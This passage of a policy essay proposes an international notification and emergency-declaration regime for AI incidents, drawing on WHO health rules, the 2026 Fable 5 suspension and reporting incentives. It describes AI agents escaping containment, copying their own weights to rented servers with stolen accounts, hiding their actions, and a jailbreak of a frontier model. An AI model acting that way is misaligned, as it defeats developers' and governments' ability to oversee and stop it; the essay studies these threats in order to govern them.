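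The cleanest solution is to separate the people who provide facts from the people who assess those facts. The developer's engineers are often the only ones who know whether a model is still running or what it can do, so the committee has to hear from them. It could question them as witnesses, then ask them to leave before it discusses its advice. The members would have no income, shares or job offers from any frontier developer, either now or in the past two years.

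That would exclude a lot of talented people, but it would leave staff of government AI safety institutes, cybersecurity specialists, some academics and former employees who have sold their shares. Most of the questions don't require experience training a frontier model. A network engineer can check whether a server is still sending traffic, and an expert on power grids knows better than any AI researcher what happens when a grid fails. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025 with 40 seats, could supply some of the names.

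Outside evaluators are a harder case. A small group such as METR may know a model better than anyone else outside the company that built it, but it needs that company's permission to see the model, so it has a reason not to offend the company. It seems wiser to treat evaluators as witnesses too.

National loyalty is harder to exclude. Health emergency committees include an expert whom the affected state nominates. After an AI incident, the developer's home state and the states with victims could all claim the right to nominate an expert, and each should probably have it.

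### How much certainty a declaration needs

Someone who declares an emergency can be wrong in two ways, and the cost of each mistake determines how certain they need to be. Call the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a missed emergency *M*. If the probability of a true emergency is *p*, the expected cost of declaring is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of staying silent is *pM*. Declaring is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

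*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that 2% of the serious reports that reach the decider are true emergencies, and that one report contains evidence 20 times more likely to appear in an emergency than otherwise. Of 1,000 serious reports, 20 would be emergencies and 980 would not. If the evidence appears in 80% of the emergencies, or 16 reports, it appears in 4% of the others, or about 39. So 16 of the 55 reports with this evidence are true emergencies, and the probability *p* that this report is one of them is about 29%.

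If a missed emergency does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for declaring is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a probability of 29%, the decider should therefore declare, even though the alarm will probably be false. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the decider should not declare. Declaring at 29% makes sense whenever a miss would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

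| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Decision at 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Don't declare |
| 2 times | 33% | Don't declare |
| 9 times | 10% | Declare |
| 99 times | 1% | Declare |

The last row also supports having a level of alert below an emergency. A false alert that takes developers an afternoon of searching does far less harm than a false emergency, so the threshold for an alert should be much lower. The same 29% can justify issuing an alert immediately and deciding later whether to declare an emergency.

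A notification alone is weak evidence by this measure. In the study by Edelstein's team, the health flowchart was about 1.5 times as likely to flag an event of real concern as any other event, so a flag would raise a 2% probability to 3%. Most of the remaining evidence has to come from verification. If a cloud provider's traffic records gave independent evidence that was five times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, they would raise the 29% probability to 67%, enough to declare an emergency even if a false alarm would be as harmful as a missed emergency. This works only if the second source is independent, because two reports based on the same developer's log are closer to one report than two.

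### Why the numbers are hard to find for AI

Health officials can use hundreds of past outbreaks to estimate how often one becomes an emergency. Nobody has ever declared an AI emergency, so a similar estimate for AI depends heavily on which events one counts. One standard way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If there have been ten serious AI break-ins and no emergencies, this gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. If one counts 1,000 lesser alarms instead, it gives 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. Evidence that is 20 times more likely in an emergency than otherwise would then raise the probability to about 65% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

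The strength of the evidence is just as uncertain. Nobody can know that a sign is 20 times more likely in an emergency without knowing how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Only the developers have those records, and each new model may behave differently from the last. An agent that hides its actions could also make a real emergency look like normal operation.

Estimates of *M* vary the most. Some researchers think a runaway AI system could kill everyone, while others expect only an afternoon of costly repair work for a few engineers. Anyone who assigns a large enough value to extinction will get a threshold so close to zero that every strange log entry justifies declaring an emergency. A partial remedy is to count only the harm that a declaration could prevent. If governments could do nothing to stop the system, or if the developer has already stopped it, a declaration prevents little,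 however bad the event is.

False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. The first might lose the developer some customers and make government officials work through a weekend. After five, officials may ignore the sixth even if it is real. False alarms mostly harm the developer and its home state, while a missed emergency may harm people elsewhere, such as at a port in Chile. An official who hears mainly from the developer and its home state will set the threshold for declaring an emergency too high.

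The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. In January 2020 the choice was between declaring an emergency on the 23rd and meeting again a week later. Waiting is worthwhile if better evidence is coming soon and little can go wrong in the meantime, but a great deal can go wrong with an AI system that copies itself.

The formula is therefore more useful before an incident than during one, when nobody should simply accept its answer. Governments could agree in advance, for example, that missing a loss of control is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, and tell the decider to act once the probability of a loss of control reaches 10%. They would then debate how bad each error is before they knew whose company was involved.

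### Two cases

The draft conditions lead to different results for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and for a hypothetical case in which an AI agent spreads by itself. In the second case, the agent has copied its own weights out of the company. At 9 am on Monday, the developer reports 40 copies running on servers in Brazil, India and Poland, which the agent rented with stolen accounts. By 3 pm there are 80. The developer has cancelled every account it knows about, but new copies keep appearing.

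| Condition | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 21 July | Self-spreading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary | Unclear: nobody knew whose agent it was or whether it was still active | No: the attack was over and its source known | Yes: the ordinary remedies have failed |
| Spread | Possible: developers in many countries download files from the site | Much less likely | Yes: copies are in three countries |
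| Coordination | Yes: any government with a frontier developer might have had to act | No: both companies are American | Yes: three governments must act almost at once |
| Result | Alert | No emergency | Emergency |

An alert on 16 July would have meant asking every frontier developer to search its logs. Declaring a full emergency would have been hard to justify, because the attacks on the site had stopped three days earlier and governments would have had nothing to do except search. By 21 July OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own, and a declaration could have prevented very little.

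That result depends on trusting OpenAI's statement that the incident was under control, although its agents had already escaped again that month after staff had dealt with an earlier escape. A decider who knew this might sensibly have kept the alert in force until someone outside OpenAI had checked, but nobody outside OpenAI knew it in July.

The self-spreading agent meets all three conditions, although nobody has been hurt. The evidence is also good enough, because it comes from the developer, which has the records and no reason to invent a story that damages it. If the number of copies kept doubling every six hours, a committee that took two days to meet would find more than 20,000, though growth would almost certainly slow before then because every copy of a frontier model needs a set of expensive chips. The need for chips also makes a declaration worthwhile, since relatively few data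 centres can run such a model and their governments know where most of them are. But if Brazil and India disconnect their servers on Monday night and Poland waits until Wednesday, the Polish copies can start again elsewhere.

A third case is harder than either of these. Suppose the developer finds one copy on a server in Poland and has it deleted, but can't tell whether the agent made others. If it didn't, the ordinary remedy has worked and the emergency is over. If it did, governments still don't know of any copy to disconnect. An official would do best to issue an alert that night, ask the large data centres to look for the model, and decide again after 24 hours based on their answers.

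## What a declaration sets in motion, and how it ends

Under the International Health Regulations, the temporary recommendations that come with a declaration are only advice. A declaration therefore works mainly by getting officials in many countries to take compatible steps at the same time.

### Temporary recommendations in health

Article 18 of the regulations lists the measures that the Director-General can recommend. For travellers, these range from no special measures, through checks on travel history, proof of vaccination, medical examinations and quarantine, to refusal of entry. The Director-General can give the affected country different advice from other countries.

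Article 17 requires the Director-General to consider the scientific evidence, the Emergency Committee's advice and the views of the states directly concerned when choosing what to recommend. A recommended measure must not disrupt travel and trade, or intrude on people, more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well. If vaccinating travellers before departure would stop the spread as effectively as closing a border, the Director-General should recommend vaccination.

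Under Article 15, the advice lapses after three months unless the Director-General extends it, which can be done for up to three months at a time. The Director-General can also end it early. It can't continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The assembly meets every May, so the advice can last at most about two years.

The mpox emergency of 2024 went through the whole cycle. A new variant had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to neighbouring countries, some of which had never reported mpox. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 14 August 2024 and issued recommendations five days later. He asked the affected countries to improve testing, prepare to vaccinate people at risk, and work together at their borders without imposing general restrictions on travel or trade.

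The committee reviewed the evidence in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Each time it advised continuing the emergency, and Tedros extended the recommendations. In September 2025 it advised him to end the emergency, and he did so on the 5th, after 387 days. Cases and deaths had been falling for some time in the worst-affected countries, and doctors knew more about how the virus spread and who was most at risk. Mpox had not disappeared, and WHO kept in force its "standing recommendations", longer-term advice that doesn't depend on an emergency.

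The polio emergency is a warning about how long a declaration can last. WHO's Director-General declared it on 5 May 2014, and it is still in force more than eleven years later, although the second World Health Assembly after the declaration met in May 2015. The committee has met over 40 times and has always found that the spread of polio remains an emergency, which WHO treats as grounds for new recommendations. There is a decent case for this each time, because the world is close to eradicating the disease and the declaration keeps pressure on governments to vaccinate. But governments are unlikely to treat the emergency as urgent after eleven years.

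### What an AI declaration could ask for

An AI declaration would need its own list of measures. The table arranges six from mild to severe.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How fast | Can it be undone? | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to defenders | Receiving body, national cyber response teams | Minutes to hours | Partly: a correction can follow, but attackers may have read the warning | Still works |
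| Patches and revoked credentials | Software makers, victims, cloud providers | Minutes for a password, days or weeks for a patch | Yes | Still works |
| Help to affected states | Other governments, response teams, developers | Hours remotely, days in person | Yes | Still works |
| Limits on tools or access | Developer, makers of applications | Hours to days | Yes | Affects only the developer's own service |
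| Suspension of a service | Developer, cloud provider | Hours | Yes, but customers can't recover lost time | Other copies keep running |
| Pause in a training run | Developer, data centre | Minutes to hours | Yes, from the last saved version | Can delay only the next model |

The first three measures protect the targets, so they don't depend on the developer's control of the model. Their weakness is that many people have to act. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but a patch protects only the organisations that install it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building shutdown protocols, circuit breakers and the means to distribute patches before a crisis. In other industries, circuit breakers are automatic rules that stop a system when its activity passes a set limit. Wilkinson and colleagues also want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crisis response,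 which would give an affected state an obvious place to ask for help.

A developer can limit a model in many ways, such as removing its internet access, stopping it from running code, serving only vetted customers, or diverting risky requests to a weaker model. Most users can keep working under such limits, so a rule like Article 17 would usually require a government to try them before asking for a suspension.

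Suspending a model is quick, but it can also cause damage. If waterworks in five countries use an agent built on one model and the developer switches the model off without notice, the pumps may stop just as they would after a fault. Organisations that run critical services need a few hours' warning, an older model to fall back on, or staff who can take over by hand.

A pause in training makes sense when the danger comes from the training itself, for instance if agents keep escaping from their training environment. Engineers save the model at regular intervals, so a pause loses little work, but idle chips still cost money. A company that rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each would pay $7.2 million for every idle day. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm the pause without help from the data centre's operator, who can see how much power the chips are using.

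Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Websites can remove the files and large data centres can refuse to run the model, but these steps only slow people down. Governments would have to rely on warnings, patches and help. Any government that wants the option of suspending a model needs to think about this before the developer releases the weights.

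### Who could order these measures today

An international declaration would be advice, so national or EU law would have to supply any compulsion.

The European Union has the most complete set of powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses such a request risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. But the procedure suits a dispute that lasts months. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the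 Act sets no timetable for an order needed the same night.

China is fitting AI into its existing general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues describe the four phases in its Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease. The 2025 guidelines for generative AI adopt the same phases. Under them, companies should prepare for emergencies, automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when an emergency occurs, and assess their own response afterwards.

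The law requires officials to choose measures in proportion to the danger and to stop them once it is under control, much like the health rules. But the AI guidelines are only recommendations, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly address content and security, not catastrophes. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI goes further by setting "yellow lines" as early warnings of dangerous capabilities and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release.

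The United States has no law written for AI emergencies. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

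The bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that threshold exempts a new model in its first months, when people know least about it.

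In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal had become law by early December. Democrats will have a new chance to legislate when they take control of Congress next year, but President Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). The accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary.

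### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government suspended a frontier model anyway, with a law meant for exports.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either version, abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

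Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, which took less than seven hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which is critical of the order, puts the shutdown before midnight, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported it at 12.25 am.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" but did not specify them. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

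#### What the danger was

The two sides disagree about why it happened, but both accept that a partner company had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic and CNN identify the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to repair or withdraw the model.

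Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, said the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and reports that all of them could write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

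If that is right, the suspension removed almost no dangerous capability. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but it named the models, so outsiders with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published nothing comparable. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic claims that the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

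During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller program that screens requests. By the company's own measurement, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Officials could reasonably argue that Anthropic would have moved more slowly if Fable had stayed on sale. That argument supports setting a deadline for the repair, but it hardly justifies switching off the model for every user in the world.

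The jailbreak would have justified at most an alert under the draft conditions for an AI emergency, because the model was under its developer's control, nobody had reported serious harm, and an ordinary remedy was available.

#### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds he cited. The first is a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second concerns exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, although the order applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians.

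It is also unclear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the export control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress has been considering a bill to change this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order, before the letter was public, that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

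No court settled the question, so the department could use the same reasoning again. Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

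#### What the procedure lacked

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the order, and who would decide. The last two questions show how little anyone outside the administration knew about how the suspension could end, and a company can't work towards ending a suspension without knowing what is required.

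The order also had no end date. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes it as applying "until further notice". Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and argued that the law did not require them to.

Foreign users had no say, although the order was about them. Under a regime like the one for health emergencies, the United States would have told other governments about the danger, and they could have decided whether to protect themselves. Instead, their companies lost a tool overnight, and their cyber defenders lost one of the best means of finding flaws. The organisations that got Mythos back on 26 June were American, and partners abroad were still waiting on 30 June.

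### Safeguards for an emergency power

The gaps in the June order suggest what a better procedure would contain. The rules below could go into a national law, and a treaty could include them for every member to adopt.

1. *Written reasons.* Within 24 hours, the authority gives the company a document that describes the danger, grades the evidence as suspected, probable or confirmed, lists the milder measures it considered, and states what would end the order. It publishes a version without the technical details within a week.
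2. *Automatic expiry.* A suspension lapses after seven days, and a milder limit after 30. The three months that health officials use would be too long for a suspension, because a rival can take a model's customers in weeks.
3. *A heavier burden for each renewal.* Suspicion may be enough to start a suspension. The first renewal needs probable evidence, and the second needs evidence that somebody independent has confirmed.
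4. *Appeal.* A small tribunal with its own technical staff decides within 72 hours, while the order stays in force. Customers can appeal as well as the developer.
5. *A public review.* Within six months, people who took no part in the decision publish a report on whether the evidence was sound and the measure worked.

The formula that weighs a false alarm against a missed emergency also supports the heavier burden. Suppose that on the first day, an attack with the model would do nine times as much harm as a needless suspension, which puts the threshold for acting at a 10% probability of an attack. A week later, defenders have repaired many of the flaws and an attack would do only three times as much harm, so the threshold rises to 25%. After another week of repairs, the two harms are equal and the threshold is 50%. A government that can't show stronger evidence by then should let the suspension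 lapse.

Authorities also need agreed criteria for severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has begun to draft some for jailbreaks. The criteria would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the first score would have been close to zero. The criteria are sensible, but the companies they would apply to shouldn't decide the final scores.

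#### The objection that emergencies last

Critics of emergency powers argue that governments rarely give them up, and the American record supports this view. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than 45 years. An American declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a signature. Automatic expiry is therefore weak on its own, and ending an emergency has to depend mainly on the rising burden of proof and the tribunal.

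Officials can also use old emergencies for new purposes. A Harvard Law Review essay considers which other laws might have supported the Fable order. One candidate was an emergency that Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology. The essay finds that it fits badly, but it was available to consider only because it had never ended. An AI law should tie each order to one incident and prohibit officials from using that order for another.

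The Fable order did not last, even though it had no expiry date. Anthropic was losing business, and the government risked damaging confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein pointed out at the time. Companies still face the threat of another order. Kessler told the House committee that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. That process is not very voluntary if a company can lose its main product by opting out. Expiry rules can do little about this kind of pressure, so the written reasons and the review need to be public.

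#### The objection that emergencies help rivals

A suspended company loses customers to competitors whose models may be just as dangerous. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, according to Rozenshtein. The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic.

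The evidence for favouritism is mixed. A divided appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, though that was a different decision under different rules. Amazon had a large investment to lose if Anthropic suffered. OpenAI also faced restrictions, limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. But nobody has explained why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order.

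An equal-testing rule would help. The authority would have to run the same attack on every comparable model before it suspends one, or within 48 hours afterwards if the danger is immediate. If the others fail in the same way, it would have to restrict them all, restrict none, or justify the difference in writing. With the right access, engineers could run a test like Anthropic's in a day or two. The tests would also show when a suspension is pointless because a model with public weights can do the same thing.

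The Commerce Department had no law designed for the purpose in June, but it acted within hours. Governments that are frightened of a model will use whatever law they can find, so denying them this power would, in practice, leave them using one without rules. Even Anthropic, on the evening of the order, wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The best counterargument is that officials will use a convenient power more often than an awkward one. The tribunal and the public review might discourage this, because officials would know that someone would check their evidence.

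### Ending an AI emergency

Health officials can usually tell when an outbreak is over. They declare the end of an Ebola outbreak after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest usual incubation period, because anyone infected by the last known patient would have fallen ill by then.

AI has no incubation period, and a stolen copy of a model can sit on a disk for years and still work when somebody starts it. An emergency should therefore end when governments no longer need to act together and urgently. If it lasted until no copies remained, the theft of a model's weights would create an emergency as long as the one over polio. For the agent that copied itself to servers in Brazil, India and Poland, governments might end the emergency once the developer has closed the route by which the agent escaped, data centres in the affected countries have searched their machines, and two weeks have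 passed without a new copy. Two weeks is arbitrary, but it would give the data centres time to search again.

Some of the danger would remain, as it did with mpox, and standing advice could deal with that. Data centres could keep checking for the stolen model, and software makers could keep fixing the flaws it is good at finding, without an emergency declaration.

The measures can end at different times. Users who protect hospitals or power grids could get a suspended model back first, as some American organisations did on 26 June, followed by the public a few days later. Foreign hospitals should be in the first group too. When the last measure ends, somebody has to tell everyone who received the original warning, or network engineers abroad may still be blocking harmless addresses a year later.

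## Why governments might refuse or ignore such a regime, and how it might still be adopted

Under a notification regime, governments would have to report bad news about their own companies and trust other governments not to overreact. The international health rules have long relied on a similar bargain. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes it as one in which states report disease early and limit health measures that harm trade. Governments have often broken both promises, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

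### The price of reporting

South Africa told the WHO on 24 November 2021 that scientists had found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon known as Omicron. According to the article *Omicron*, the United Kingdom was the first country to ban flights from southern Africa, and others followed. *The End of the Beginning?* describes severe economic damage, especially to tourism. The bans also came late. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* records that scientists later found the variant in South African samples from 8 November. By the time the UK lifted its ban on 15 December, Omicron was the dominant strain there. South Africa had followed the reporting rules, and critics feared that the bans would discourage other countries from reporting.

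During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that their governments wanted political cover at home. Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, report a similar case from February 2020, when an official in Oman told a government committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

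*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) examines the West African Ebola epidemic, when more than 40 states restricted travel against the WHO's advice. Only two did so before the WHO declared an emergency, more than four months after its first notice, so the affected countries faced few official barriers for having reported. The largest number acted in the two weeks after the declaration, even allowing for the severity of the outbreak and media attention. This is a good reason to issue many quiet notices about AI incidents and very few declarations. But it is only one outbreak, and after the Omicron report states imposed travel bans within days, without any new declaration.

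Worsnop gives two reasons why governments impose useless barriers. Some don't know which measures work, and good advice solves that. Others know but face pressure to act anyway, and they will stop only if ignoring the advice has bad consequences for them. The WHO can publish the names of states that impose excessive measures, but it did not do so in 2009 or 2014, probably because it depends on those states for money and cooperation.

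In an AI incident, governments might also ignore advice by doing too little, such as by refusing to disconnect a data centre where an escaped agent is running. Publicly naming these governments may not be enough, but other governments could at least block traffic from the data centre.

Decent evidence suggests that punishing disclosure discourages it. *Concealing Disease* examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both unwillingness and a lack of capacity caused delays. Reluctance to report also occurs within countries. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, an investigator recalls a town that didn't want to officially declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourism.

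The same evidence suggests that rewards could encourage governments to report. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports of meningitis from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore expect trouble for its pilgrims. In 1996, an international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which gave governments a reason to report.

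Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis cases fell by about five percentage points a year under the Saudi rule, then rose by about six points a year under the vaccine scheme. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change significantly. The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", where a government could more plausibly claim to have no cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that such data can't prove causation, and the WHO improved its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began. Still, the pattern suggests that governments respond to incentives when deciding whether to report.

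Developers and their home governments have similar worries about AI. In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details and conversation titles. A week later, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. It mentioned the breach, but its main complaints were about training data and the lack of age checks.

An AI regime could also reward states that report promptly with a team of engineers, early access to patches, and temporary use of a model like Claude Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws. This help may be AI's closest equivalent to a vaccine. It would be valuable to a country with a damaged port, but much less so to the United States, which already has the models and the engineers.

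Governments could also promise not to ban a model for, say, two weeks after a prompt report, unless the body receiving the report recommended a ban. Judging by their record in health emergencies, about a quarter of them would probably break the promise. Nor would the promise stop customers from leaving. During the SARS outbreak, visits to Beijing's main attractions fell by 80%, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, partly because people chose to stay away.

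### Leaving and opting out

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, his administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, arguing that they would interfere with America's right to make its own health policy.

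WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which reproduces the amended regulations, gives this argument little support. The regulations define temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. A defender of the American decision could point out that WHO advice still creates political pressure, but governments have resisted that pressure easily enough.

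The administration would probably object to an AI regime in similar terms. But it has agreed to exchange warnings with China, so it seems to object more to international bodies with authority than to warnings themselves. An AI agreement could put the duty to notify in one part and an international official's power to declare an emergency in an optional second part. The United States could then sign only the first. This would weaken declarations, but without notices from the United States, the official would have little evidence for declaring an emergency.

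### National advantage and secrecy

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. China, they write, cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments see frontier AI as a source of national power, so each fears that any rule will slow it more than its rival.

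This explains why no treaty limits what companies can build, but it is a weaker objection to notification, because a short warning about an escaped agent does not slow the next training run. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the nuclear notification convention in 1986, during an arms race, and excluded their weapons from it.

The problem is harder when the rival may be behind the incident. Anthropic, for example, judged that the Chinese state was behind the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Washington would be reluctant to tell Beijing what investigators had found while they were still watching the intruders. Even an accurate report of stolen weights could help a rival's spies identify a company with poor security. An agreement could therefore let a state withhold a notice from a government it reasonably suspects, provided it still warns the victims' governments. Some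 states would abuse this exception, because almost any embarrassing theft can be blamed on foreign spies.

Military secrecy would remain an obstacle even if a treaty exempted military systems, because a government could still classify an incident that endangers civilians abroad.

### States with no frontier developer

Most countries that an AI incident might harm have no frontier developer to regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many poorer countries put access to chips, data and models ahead of regulation, because they depend on technology from the United States or China. Even rich countries have not matched the companies' spending. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, less than the major companies now spend in a week.

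These states do have some bargaining power, partly because they may hold evidence that others need. Indonesia withheld samples of a dangerous bird flu virus in the late 2000s because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that receive the samples contribute vaccines or money. After an AI incident, the victim's logs may be the only record of what an agent did outside the developer's network. A victim state could offer these logs in return for a full account of the incident and help with repairs. Withholding them for long would put other people at risk, as it did in Indonesia's case, so it is better to agree on this exchange in advance.

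Other states control parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers depend on. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. By comparison, each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, host companies that chipmakers can't replace. But cutting off supplies over a late incident report would be far out of proportion, and Taiwan in particular can't risk a quarrel with the United States.

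Most countries probably have the most bargaining power as customers. A government that buys AI services can insist that the contract require the developer to tell it directly about any incident affecting its systems. This needs no treaty, and twenty small countries could use the same clause. However, a large developer may decide that it can do without one ministry's business.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

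Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that these obstacles will give way in normal times. They argue that a crisis could break the deadlock by forcing quick decisions, weakening vetoes and making inaction more costly than cooperation. They base this on three cases:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08.** Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act, and their staff understood how the panic was spreading. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold.
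- **WannaCry.** In May 2017, this malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the attack by buying a web domain. The UK reformed its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.
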